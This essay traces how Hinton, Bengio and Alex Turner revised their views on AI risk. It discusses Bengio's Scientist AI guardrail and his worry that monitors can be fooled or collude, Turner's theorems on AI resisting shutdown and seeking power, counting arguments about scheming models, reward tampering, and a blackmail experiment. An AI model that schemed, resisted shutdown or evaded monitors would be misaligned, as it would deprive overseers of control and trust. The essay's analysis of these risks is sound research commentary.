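Hinton's work also changed, and he says in the documentary that warning people is now his "main mission". But he took this up after changing his mind, and he had retired, so he had no new employer whose opinions he might have absorbed.

Hinton changed his mind about the danger of AI without repenting of his work. He told Newsnight in January 2026 that it makes him very sad that he put his life into something that has become extremely dangerous while people fail to take the danger seriously. Yet he would make the same decisions again in the same position, because others would have developed the technology without him. This is consistent with his main mistake having been about timing. Someone who believes that the machines are at least 55 years away can reasonably carry on with the research and leave the problem of control to future generations.

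## Yoshua Bengio's change of mind and his explanations of it

Yoshua Bengio understood the main argument for AI risk about four years before it frightened him. He has tried several times to explain the delay, and his explanations have become more self-critical. He wrote the earliest, an essay, in August 2023, only months after changing his mind, and it is the best guide to the order of events.

### From Russell's book to ChatGPT

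Bengio began his research career in 1986 and spent most of it working on the hypothesis that a few simple principles explain intelligence, much as a few laws explain much of physics. He was interested in AI's effects on society well before 2023. His discussions with social scientists led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and he later led an international working group on the subject. But he expected AI to do good on the whole if governments regulated against discrimination and banned autonomous weapons.

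He also read a preprint of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that superhuman AI could endanger humanity if people fail to control it. Bengio wrote that he understood the argument "intellectually" but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. AI that distant would probably work quite differently from anything he was training, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but because he expected human-level AI to be a long way off, he went on trying to make AI smarter.

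When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some odd cases in which it produced incoherent text and took them as a sign that it was still far from being able to reason. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. To his surprise, the system had mastered language, and it could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at this. By August, he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

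### The gap he was trying to close

Psychologists call fast, intuitive thinking, such as reading a road sign, "system 1", and slow, deliberate reasoning, such as multiplying 17 by 24, "system 2". Bengio thought that neural networks were good at system 1 but bad at system 2. He had argued in his papers that they lacked some necessary ingredients, and he had spent almost a decade trying to supply them, starting with his work on attention. This mechanism lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter for the current step. Language models now rely on it.

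GPT-4 alarmed Bengio because it had narrowed the gap without any of the missing ingredients. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had kept the same basic design and used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. He had also been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks that he thought might close the rest of the gap. If making the networks bigger had closed part of it, and he had a plausible idea for closing the rest, he could hardly go on believing that it would take a century. A colleague without such an idea would have had less reason to be alarmed by GPT-4.

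Outsiders could not check how promising his method was, and researchers tend to overrate their own methods. However, progress by others has since supported his forecast. In a 2025 talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had overcome barriers that he and others had expected to last many more years.

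The new date also changed the kind of AI he had to worry about, because AI that arrives within twenty years will probably be a neural network trained much like the ones he already knew. He started to read more about AI safety, and in the August essay he concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. (An agent takes actions to achieve goals, rather than only answering questions.) He also worried about misuse, since a person with little money or technical skill could retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes.

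### Five accounts of one change

Bengio has returned to the subject repeatedly. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) draws on an interview he gave Fortune in January 2026. In April he talked to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026) reprints the part about why Bengio changed his mind. *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), published by the news site Transformer in October, is an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work.

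| Date | What kept him from worrying | What changed him |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, essay (Bengio) | Human-level AI seemed very distant, and he had not absorbed Russell's argument emotionally | ChatGPT and GPT-4, over a winter and a spring |
| 2025, FAR.AI talk (Bengio) | He knew some of the arguments but did not take them seriously | "Love, not fear", for his children and grandchild |
| January 2026, Fortune (Goldman) | "Motivated cognition", which blocks thoughts that threaten a person's self-image | Wondering whether his children would have a future |
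| April 2026, podcast (80000_Hours) | He was "hiding behind" the distance in time because he wanted to feel good about his work | Love of his children, which was strong enough to counter that wish |
| October 2026, open letter (Bengio) | He "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" | Cognitive dissonance after ChatGPT, and the thought of his children and grandchildren |

Most of Bengio's explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. They cover what he believed (that the risks were far off), why he didn't examine that belief (motivated reasoning, since he wanted to feel good about his work), and why he eventually did (his love for his family). Parts of the later explanations already appear in his 2023 essay, where he mentions a 20-month-old grandchild who was "very present" in his thoughts and admits to "somehow looking the other way", but he gave these points less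 weight then.

His accounts conflict on how quickly it happened. In the essay, Bengio says he first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes, and his concern "gradually grew" over the following months. In the open letter, he says the dissonance became too much when ChatGPT came out, and "at that moment" he felt he had no choice. The essay is more likely to be right because it was written at the time, and people tend to remember and describe a slow change as a sudden one.

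Bengio's explanations also differ on whether his old estimate of when advanced AI would arrive was an honest mistake or an excuse. This matters to an outsider because an honest mistake would mean he changed his mind when the evidence changed, while an excuse would mean he could have seen the danger earlier and ChatGPT only made it impossible to ignore. He now leans towards calling it an excuse, but he may be too hard on himself. In 2015 Hinton also thought advanced AI was more than fifty years away, yet he was already pessimistic about the outcome, so someone building AI could hold that estimate without using it to reassure himself. But Hinton also continued his research, and believing that advanced AI was far off made that easier for both men.

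Bengio's later accounts also describe more exposure to the arguments before 2023. The essay mentions only Russell's book. In the FAR.AI talk he said he had read "a number of books", and he told Wiblin that he had been exposed to the worry about loss of control for more than a decade, partly through his student David Krueger. Other people could confirm these facts, so they deserve more trust than his account of his motives, and they make it harder to attribute the delay to ignorance.

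It is unclear how much Bengio remembers of his earlier thinking. Wiblin reminded him that in 2019 he had apparently called worries about loss of control "ridiculous" in The New York Times. Bengio agreed that he had probably meant the scenario of the *Terminator* films, added that he rarely used such words, and said he knew what he had been thinking. He was reconstructing a seven-year-old remark from what he knew of himself, as most people would have to.

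Bengio wrote the October letter to persuade employees of AI companies to leave. By admitting that he once believed what he needed to believe, he invites readers to ask whether they are doing the same. That purpose doesn't make the admission false. But Wiblin pointed out that the other side can offer the same kind of explanation, and say that people worry about AI because they have read too much science fiction or want their safety work to be important. Wiblin finds such explanations unpersuasive when people apply them to him. Bengio agreed that it is still necessary to answer the arguments one by one.

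### Answering the sceptics

By his own account, Bengio had hoped that someone would have a reassuring answer. He looked for one by talking to people who thought AI would be fine, including his friend Yann LeCun. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) explains why they had not convinced him.

Bengio told those who thought human-level AI was many decades off that nobody could rule out its arriving with one more trick on top of existing methods. One such trick might be to combine GPT-4's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. He added that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, so uncertainty about the date is a reason to start on them early. He also disagreed with those who expected AI to stop at human level. Once AI matched the best human AI researchers, he argued,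 a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, and they might get from human-level to superhuman AI in months.

Some people trusted that superhuman AI would be kind, or would at least find it worthwhile to make a deal with us. Bengio replied that deals last when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, which would not be true of humans and a superhuman AI.

His most detailed reply was to people who expected companies to design only well-behaved systems. Suppose a company gives an AI system a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the system can easily achieve the goal in a way that satisfies every reasonable interpretation of the rules, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has to search for a solution that satisfies some interpretation, which may be one the company never intended, as corporate lawyers already do with tax law. A more capable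 system would be better at this search, so the same rules would give less protection as AI improved. The argument assumes that the system treats the rules as an obstacle, though not that it is hostile. A sceptic can reply that good training might make the system care about what people meant.

The essay relies heavily on the burden of proof. Bengio thinks the stakes are so high that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. This is a good reason to do safety research, but it is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. In October 2025 Fortune quoted him saying that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. By that standard he would demand the same precautions whether he thought the risk was 2% or 50%, so his demands are a poor guide to his estimate.

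### Scientist AI

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop a technical solution he calls Scientist AI. As originally proposed, the system would understand the world without trying to achieve anything in it.

Bengio's reasoning starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself. He thinks both stages of current training produce goals nobody chose. When a model learns to imitate human text, it may absorb human drives such as self-preservation. When developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success, it may learn to cheat or seek power to get the reward. In the FAR.AI talk, he compared this to training an actor, who learns to imitate and please people. He would rather train a psychologist, who tries to work out why people say what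 they say.

Bengio explains how this would work most fully in the transcript published by 80,000 Hours. LawZero would use much the same text as other developers but label it differently. Nearly all of it would be labelled "somebody said this", while a small number of statements, such as mathematical theorems with verified proofs and the outputs of computer programs, would be labelled "this is true". The system would then learn to explain why people had said the things in the first group, and its explanations would have to be statements about the world, each with a probability. Whenever it read a claim, it would also have to estimate how likely the claim was to be true.

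If the system reads a thousand posts that say the Earth is flat, for example, it could explain them by supposing either that the Earth is flat or that it is round and some people falsely believe otherwise. To use invented numbers, the posts might be five times as likely if the Earth is flat, while all the flight times and satellite data the system has also read might be a million times as likely if it is round. Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplying the odds, so a system that started with even odds should favor a round Earth by 200,000 to 1. A user could then ask about the shape of the Earth with the "this is true" label and get the system's own estimate instead of an imitation of what somebody might say.

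The theorems are there to teach the system the difference between the two labels, so that it can apply the second one to subjects users are more likely to ask about, such as psychology or politics, where verified facts are scarce. Wiblin wondered whether this would work so far from mathematics. Bengio expected that if it failed, the system would give probabilities nowhere near 0 or 1, showing that it was uncertain. That would be a safe way to fail, but it would make the system much less useful for most questions about human life.

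Even a predictor could be dangerous if its developers rewarded it for being right in the future. It might lie today to get more computing power for tomorrow's predictions, or prefer a world without people because such a world would be easier to predict. Bengio therefore requires what he calls consequence invariance, which means training may only measure how well the system explains past data, never the effects of its answers. A climate model similarly gives the same forecast whether or not the forecast leads people to do something stupid.

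LawZero would first use the predictor as a guardrail around other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, software would use the predictor to estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and would block the action if that probability was above some threshold. Many companies already use AI systems as monitors, but Bengio thinks that a weak monitor is easy to fool and a strong one may itself be deceptive. A predictor with no goals would have no reason to collude with the agent.

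### From predictor to agent

Customers want agents, so a predictor alone would not replace the systems that worry Bengio. At FAR.AI, an audience member asked whether somebody could simply turn a Scientist AI into an agent, and Bengio admitted that he didn't have all the answers. By April 2026, his plan included building an agent from the predictor. A developer can use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, then choose the action with the highest probability.

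An agent that searches hard for good actions may also find ones that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Bengio proposes using the same network as both agent and guardrail and training the two together, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. He says he can prove that if a network with random weights could achieve a harmful goal only by incredible luck, such a system has an exponentially small chance of achieving it. Roughly, training starts with a network too incompetent to do harm and moves it towards accurate prediction, with a penalty for any shift towards scheming.

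The claimed guarantee doesn't cover people who use the system to do harm, and it applies only to a system trained by this method from the beginning, which would cost billions of dollars at the scale of the leading models. LawZero intends to start with small networks and retrained versions of existing models, but the guarantee does not hold for the retrained models. As of April, Bengio had also not yet published the mathematics, so outsiders could not check the work that he gave as the main reason for his growing optimism.

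Critics have doubted whether the system could compete. Commenting on the post by 80000_Hours, Linch imagined two armies with superintelligent AI, one whose AI tells soldiers where to aim and another whose AI does the shooting itself. The second would probably win, and a business that only takes advice from AI could similarly lose to one run entirely by AI. Linch knew about the plan for an agent but couldn't see how it would perform as well without reinforcement learning. Bengio had answered a similar question from Wiblin by saying that the system could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. This is reasonable in principle, but nobody will know until the system is built whether it is good enough for companies to want it.

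Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought people would misuse an honest superhuman predictor even if it worked. A few would ask it whether their plan for building superintelligence was likely to kill everyone, and stop if the answer was yes. Others would just ask it how to build superintelligence, and still others would go ahead with a risky plan so that reckless people didn't get there first. He concluded that the proposal needs global coordination first. Bengio largely agrees. He has said that technical safety is insufficient, and he wants a treaty under which countries develop AI safely, share the benefits and do not use it to dominate each other.

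### More hopeful and more alarmed

In the Fortune interview, Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. The headline applies those words to "humanity's future", but a caption applies them to his outlook on AI safety, which fits the rest of the interview better. He told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to fix the problem, but was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He acknowledged that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risk share this view.

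Four days later Sharma (2026), in *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI 'could become' a weapon*, quoted him from Davos as saying that developers were making AI more powerful without "a steering wheel or a brake". By September he sounded more worried. In The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, he said there is a reason companies themselves talk about losing control, and called for international controls like those on nuclear weapons. The next day Canada and Germany announced 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero. In the October letter he told people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies, and wrote that he had "never been more confident" that we are on a path to AI under human control. In November he gave the interview reported in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

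These statements are consistent if Bengio is optimistic that a safe method exists but alarmed that no one may use it in time. In a hypothetical example, the chance of losing control is 30% without such a method, and Bengio raises his probability that Scientist AI works from 10% to 70%. If he thinks companies would adopt a working version in time in only one case out of five, the chance that it works and is adopted in time rises from 2% to 14%, and the risk falls from 29.4% to 25.8%. He could then truthfully say that he was far more optimistic about the technical problem but thought the world was almost as dangerous as before. Both risk estimates are far above the 1% he calls unacceptable.

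Bengio told Transformer in February that as evidence of the risks builds up, he becomes more optimistic that countries will cooperate, because agreement is in their rational interest. He has also changed his mind about which danger is greater. In the podcast he said that a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than loss of control, because he now saw a way to avoid losing control.

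The letter is also a recruiting appeal. Bengio wrote that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you". As an employer who wants safety researchers to leave their jobs, he has reason to describe those jobs as hopeless and his own project as promising, though he probably believes both. He conceded in the letter that people who stay at a company have more information and resources to do good with.

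### Which of his beliefs moved

The clearest change was in Bengio's estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, which went from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years. He published the new estimate within months of adopting it. The earlier estimate comes from his own recollection, but it is consistent with how he acted at the time.

His estimate of the conditional risk seems to have risen too, partly because he came to expect human-level AI sooner. In 2019 he imagined that it would use some unknown design and that other people would have plenty of time to make it safe. By 2023 he expected it to be a neural network and to arrive soon, and he told Wiblin he knew that such networks were very hard to control. He already held most of the premises, and he connected them once the expected date moved closer. His estimate has probably come down somewhat since 2025, because he now thinks the control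 problem has a solution. He has therefore moved in both directions within three years, and citing him only as a convert to alarm omits the second change.

Bengio also began to attend to a risk he had already at least partly accepted, and by his own account this was the largest part of the change. Freedom to speak explains little of it, because he was a university professor throughout and doesn't mention an employer keeping him quiet in any of his accounts. He also said "It's not money" when he told Wiblin why he had looked away from the risk.

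Bengio's work changed after his beliefs did, so it can't have caused his alarm in 2023, but it could have contributed to his optimism. He now runs LawZero, an organisation devoted to a method of his own, and his confidence in that method has grown mainly through his own work on it. He told Wiblin that everyone wants to feel good about their work, "including me", and that this makes people at AI companies too optimistic about their safety measures. The same pressure applies at LawZero. An outsider who accepts his explanation of why he was wrong before 2023 should wait for other people to check the mathematics before sharing his current confidence.

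## Alex Turner's rejection of risk arguments he had worked on

Alex Turner spent nearly three years proving theorems about why AI systems would tend to seek power, then decided they had little to do with the systems companies were building. He became more hopeful mainly because he concluded that he and other alignment researchers had misunderstood what training does to a network, whereas Hinton and Bengio became alarmed largely because machines improved faster than they had expected. Turner's reasons are technical, but an outsider can check much of his reasoning by hand.

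Turner had also spent far less time in his field than the other two had in theirs. On his personal website, TurnTrout, he dates his first work on AI safety to the spring of 2018, when he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. He changed his mind and became optimistic in the spring of 2022, about four years after he started, and published his main attack on the risk arguments in March 2024, about two years later.

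### From side effects to power

Turner's first project was about side effects. A robot told to cross a room might push a crate into a corner where nobody can retrieve it, because its orders did not mention crates. Turner generated some goals at random and penalised the robot whenever it changed its own ability to achieve them. Getting the crate stuck would put some of those goals out of reach, so the robot goes round it. This worked in small simulated worlds, but he could not explain why protecting random goals should protect anything that people care about, so he started studying power to find out.

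Turner discussed power-seeking in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk. He wanted to know why giving an AI a slightly wrong goal would lead to everybody dying and not just to somewhat bad results, and he thought power-seeking was a large part of the explanation. He said that few or no real-world objectives would turn out well if an AI competently maximised them. He gave no probability of catastrophe, but this is about as pessimistic as one can be about an AI that maximises an objective.

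Turner was also confident in his mathematics. In September 2019, Bengio, LeCun, Stuart Russell and others argued online about whether an AI would seek power if nobody designed it to. In a review of the debate, now on TurnTrout, Turner often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought everyone was confused. He thought they should have argued about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it, and that his definitions would have helped them.

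### A machine with two buttons

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the states those actions lead to. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

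They define the power of a state as the average best achievable return from it over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from state s onward, and E is the average over the reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total over future steps into an average per step.

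Suppose a machine has two buttons. Off shuts it down permanently. On leads to a room with three exits, A, B and C, and whichever exit the machine takes is also permanent. The machine's reward depends only on which of these four end states it reaches, not on how long it takes to get there. Each end state is independently assigned a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An optimal machine presses Off only if shutdown has the highest reward. Each end state has the same chance of that, so shutting down is optimal for 1/4 of the reward functions and staying on is optimal for 3/4.

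The room also has more power than shutdown. From shutdown the machine can only get shutdown's own reward, which averages 1/2. From the room it can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. (This second 3/4 is a coincidence, and a different distribution would change it. The 3/4 share of reward functions would stay the same.)

The count doesn't require any probabilities. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 9, 5, 2 and 1 to the four end states. In 6 of them the 9 lands on shutdown, and in the other 18 the machine gets the most reward by staying on. Turner and his co-authors proved a general version. Roughly, if one action leads to options that include a relabelled copy of everything a second action offers, then at least as many ways of assigning the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. If staying on led to a million end states and shutting down led to one, only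 about one reward function in a million would favour shutdown.

An optimal agent doesn't always seek power, even in this model. If the 9 is on shutdown, the machine shuts down at once. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Upgrading the teleporter would increase that person's power slightly, but for most destinations it would be a waste of time.

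Turner also used Pac-Man as an example. Dying early leads to one game-over screen, while surviving leads to many possible later ones, so most reward functions favour survival. Daniel Filan, the host, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same blank screen. Turner said that an agent that cared only about the long-run average would then have no general tendency to stay alive, and he agreed that such agents were a bad model in that case. This is a concern for anyone applying the theorem to real AI, because whoever builds the model chooses how many end screens it has.

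### Shuffled goals and trained goals

Nobody knows how to train an optimal policy for anything as complicated as the real world. One critic said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft, but was confident that AlphaStar, a system that plays it very well, would not take over the world. Turner called the assumption of optimality unrealistic in 2021. He dropped it in a follow-up with his supervisor, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which required only that changing a system's goal can redirect it from one outcome to another.

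A sloppy version of the two-button machine shows why this is enough. Suppose it reaches its favourite end state 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. Averaged over all 24 deals of the cards, it still avoids shutdown 3/4 of the time, because moving the 9 redirects it just as it would a perfect machine.

The assumption about where goals come from is harder to fix. A shuffle decides which end state gets the 9 in the example, but in real training developers choose the data and the rewards, and they will try to put the 9 where they want it. If they have rewarded a machine thousands of times for shutting down when told to, the figure of 3/4 can't be used to predict whether it will resist. The theorem is about how many possible goals favour staying on, while predicting resistance requires the probability that training will produce each of those goals.

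Turner came to believe that the gap made the result useless in practice. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post in which he had presented the theory, calling it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". In October 2024 he wrote on TurnTrout that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis but felt conflicted about the papers. He wrote, "Sometimes I fantasize about retracting" the 2021 paper, so that it would stop misleading people about what training produces. He regrets how people use the paper, but he has never said that the proofs are wrong.

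He has been less critical of the follow-up paper, writing on TurnTrout that it has a chance of applying to realistic systems and is the better paper for explaining concerns about power-seeking. But in the 2024 essay he joked that he was an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both papers as proof.

### Reward as a training signal

Much of this depends on what reward does in reinforcement learning. Suppose a network gives two possible answers to a question a 50% chance each. It produces answer A, a person approves, and the reward is 1. The training algorithm then calculates how changing each weight would make A more likely, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. Next time, the chance of A might be 52%. With a reward of 2, the algorithm would have moved the weights about twice as far. (Commonly used algorithms compare the reward with a predicted reward, but the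 principle is similar.) The network never received the number 1 as an input, and the update did not require it to have any representation of rewards.

On his website, TurnTrout, Turner compares reward to a setting that controls how much a network learns from each example. He says reward "chisels circuits" into the network. In his view, any goals the network develops depend on which circuits form, and maximizing reward is only one possible goal.

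In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner criticises an argument from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward signal, and that a clever enough system would seize control of the signal. He concluded that the method looked unpromising. Turner calls this "nonsense" and points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback has since become one of the best tools for getting language models to behave. He blames the same mistaken view of reward for the thousands of hours he spent on power-seeking theorems.

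Turner's alternative is shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope in 2022. In this theory, training gives a system many drives, or "shards", each of which becomes active in certain situations. For example, a person tends to care more about a friend when the friend is in the room, because that is where the caring developed. If AI systems are like this, they do not need one perfect goal, and a strong concern for people may be enough. Turner now wishes he had called it a frame rather than a theory, and he finds it harder to apply to chatbots than to agents.

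Several commenters on the essay thought he went too far. Some systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, search ahead for the moves that score best. Turner replied that this kind of direct search had not worked at scale, and that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero still played extremely well with its search turned off. Another commenter noted that a system that tampered with its reward signal would receive a high reward, so training would strengthen whatever had led it to tamper. Turner says the best argument against him is that human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and people often come to care about something close to their own reward.

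Turner is right that reward does not by definition become a network's goal, but that is only partly reassuring. The agent that ran to the coin's old spot fits his description, since its reward did not become its goal, but it didn't learn the goal its trainers wanted either. If rewards don't determine goals, a developer who rewards the right behaviour can't be sure of getting the right goal.

### Counting schemers

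The 2021 theorem compares numbers of possible goals, and so does a well-known argument about scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue its own goals later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the subject, explains that a non-scheming system needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. A schemer can have almost any goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well in training. Because there are many more possible schemers, we should expect training to produce one, other things equal.

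Turner thinks this is roughly no evidence. He relies on Pope and Nora Belrose, who applied the same reasoning to a case with a known answer, in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. The version of the essay on TurnTrout gives 100 million possible problems, 19,999 possible answers, and 992 problems in the training data. A function that gets all 992 right can give any answer to the rest, and almost none of these functions can add. If training picked one of them at random, the network would get an unseen problem right about once in 20,000 tries. Real networks do learn to add, so training must strongly favour some functions over others, and counting functions is a bad way to predict which ones it favours.

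Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had defended counting arguments, agreed that counting functions is a mistake. He said he had always meant to count settings of the network's weights, or computer programs, with shorter programs counting for more. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and a behaviour produced by a large share of them may well be more likely to result from training. Turner accepts that counting settings would be better. But nobody understands the space of settings well enough to do it, as Hubinger admits, and Turner considers the matter settled until someone does.

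Turner is right on the narrow point. But people who drop a bad argument for scheming should return to whatever they would have believed without it, and they need not have thought scheming very unlikely. Turner himself says he has not shown alignment to be easy. One commenter who praised the essay still put the chance of scheming at closer to 5% than 0.1% for the kind of training it covers. Turner is also sceptical of some experimental evidence. In a comment on his Alignment Forum page, *Alex Turner*, he complains that a paper on manipulation by language models claims to find scheming where there is none.

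### Systems that train on long tasks

The essay covers only language models trained mostly to imitate text and then lightly tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Turner explicitly excludes systems that developers train to be autonomous agents. Some critics find his arguments convincing for systems like the original ChatGPT, but think he has much weaker optimisation in mind than they do. They worry about systems that search hard for ways to achieve a result and keep finding new information to act on.

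One commenter asked about a system trained for an extremely long time, with rewards for results, until it learns to pursue particular outcomes in a wide range of circumstances. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", because developers who train for agency may well get it, though he did not think it would lead to doom by default. Such a system would resemble the theorem's agents more closely than a chatbot does, because it would choose actions for their long-run results, and shutdown would interfere with most of the results it might pursue. But its goal still wouldn't be chosen at random, so the theorem would not give the probability that it resists shutdown.

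The essay is therefore more reassuring the further AI can get by imitation. Another participant in the discussion hoped that imitation would take AI nearly to the point of doing safety research by itself before developers needed much riskier training. In 2024 one commenter guessed, with little confidence, that reinforcement learning on code helped about as much as doubling or tripling computing power. Since then, developers have moved towards the kind of training that Turner excluded from his argument. OpenAI trained o1 and o3, the reasoning models that surprised Bengio, with far more reinforcement learning than early chatbots received. The essay's argument now applies to less of the AI that people use than it did in March 2024, though it may be just as sound.

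### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who had not reversed position on AI risk, also criticises the theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The criticism starts from the difference between what would help an agent and what the agent will do, which also weakens Hinton's argument. An agent that also values fairness and other people's welfare may pass up power that would be useful to it. An argument for catastrophe must further show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

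Turner argues that his theorem about power-seeking does not prove that AI is dangerous. In the theorem, power means only the ability to achieve one's own goals, so a machine with the goal of saving whales would seek it too. In 2021 Turner and his co-authors conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, but they did not prove it.

Thorstad also shows that the count can easily favour pressing Off. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In a simplified version, the Off button leads to nine of the twelve end states, and in each of the nine the machine counts a different flock of sheep. 3/4 of the reward functions then favour pressing Off. If the original count showed that most machines would resist shutdown, this one shows that we could get most of them to accept something just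 as harmless by adding flocks. Anyone who replies that a sensible machine would see the nine flocks as much the same thing must concede that the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine would do, and the argument that machines would resist shutdown relied on that number.

His remaining objection, which is close to Turner's own, is that a machine acts on the goals it has, so counting the rearranged goals that would have made it act differently is little help in predicting what it will do.

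These objections do not depend on Turner's change of mind, and they are a better reason to distrust the theorem than his reversal is. But Thorstad aims to show that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail, which leaves open how likely such power-seeking is. As part of his evidence that advanced systems would not misunderstand their goals so badly, he cites GPT-4o's refusal, in conversation, to infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. What a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence of what an agent would do. The blackmail experiment that Hinton describes was artificial, but it did test how a system acted.

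### The dangers he still accepts

Even in his 2024 essay, Turner listed several ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. People might turn language models into agents and set them to work on large-scale projects. Competition might push companies to hand over economic decisions to machines. States might misuse AI, and power and wealth might become concentrated in opaque automated systems and among their owners. He also supported testing models for scheming, and rules requiring decisive action if anyone observed an AI seeking power on its own.

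He sounded more worried in *A Simple Explanation of AGI Risk*, a talk at his old college that he posted in July 2025. His gut feeling was that humanity faces at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI. He described a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with ours and which gains massive influence to stop people from getting in its way. This is an instrumental convergence argument, made three years after he began to lose faith in the classic arguments. He also said he did not think getting an AI to prioritise its developers' intended goals was a hard computer science problem. But he worried that today's methods might fail on superintelligent systems, which nobody can yet experiment on, and that competing companies would neglect safety.

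In 2026 he acted on his fear of misuse. Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose, and Fortune (2026) quoted Turner in May as saying he had spent two months trying to prevent it. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) records his resignation in an entry dated 15 July. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he organised a petition that more than 250 colleagues signed and drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, which managers ignored. He objected that the company had sold AI to the military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In Bengio's calculation, this concern belongs under B, the chance that someone deliberately orders something terrible.

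### A lower conditional risk

Turner's conditional risk fell, but probably by less than the title of his essay suggests. Part of that risk is the chance that an advanced AI single-mindedly maximises some objective, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. To use invented numbers, he might once have put these at 80% and 90%, for a risk of 72%. If he now thinks that training will produce such a maximiser only 10% of the time, the risk from this source falls to 9%, with the 90% unchanged. This would explain how he could reject the standard arguments in 2024 and still describe a power-seeking superintelligence in 2025. Misuse and competition add further risk.

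No one can say how large the fall was, because he published no figure before it. A large fall would also fit badly with his statement, in the Future of Life Institute's undated profile *Alex Turner*, that AI "will go very wrong by default". The profile mentions research he began in 2023, so this is not simply the opinion of his student years. His 10% is also close to the figures of people who remain alarmed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, his opponent on counting arguments, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Turner's figure has no deadline, so he may well be the less worried of the two, but their estimates are not far apart despite their dispute about scheming.

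Turner also seems to expect advanced AI sooner than he once did. He wrote in 2024 that he had expected a longer path to it, through robots and simulated games, and that language models had turned out to be a "friendlier and softer" path. In this he resembles the invented Tom, who expects AI sooner but thinks it less dangerous.

Turner's change of mind also came partly from a change in what he felt able to think. In a retrospective on his doctorate, which he wrote for TurnTrout within months of the change, he describes Pope bringing him a new approach to alignment in 2022. His gut feeling was that Pope was broadly right, but he had not been letting himself think so because believing that alignment was solvable seemed insufficiently sceptical. He also realised that he had privately had little hope for the older approaches, including his own, and could admit this only once he had something else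 to hope for. He wrote that he had deferred too much to high-status researchers and had stayed with power-seeking much too long because proving theorems felt good. This looks like entrenchment, although his explanation of his own motives deserves the same caution as Bengio's.

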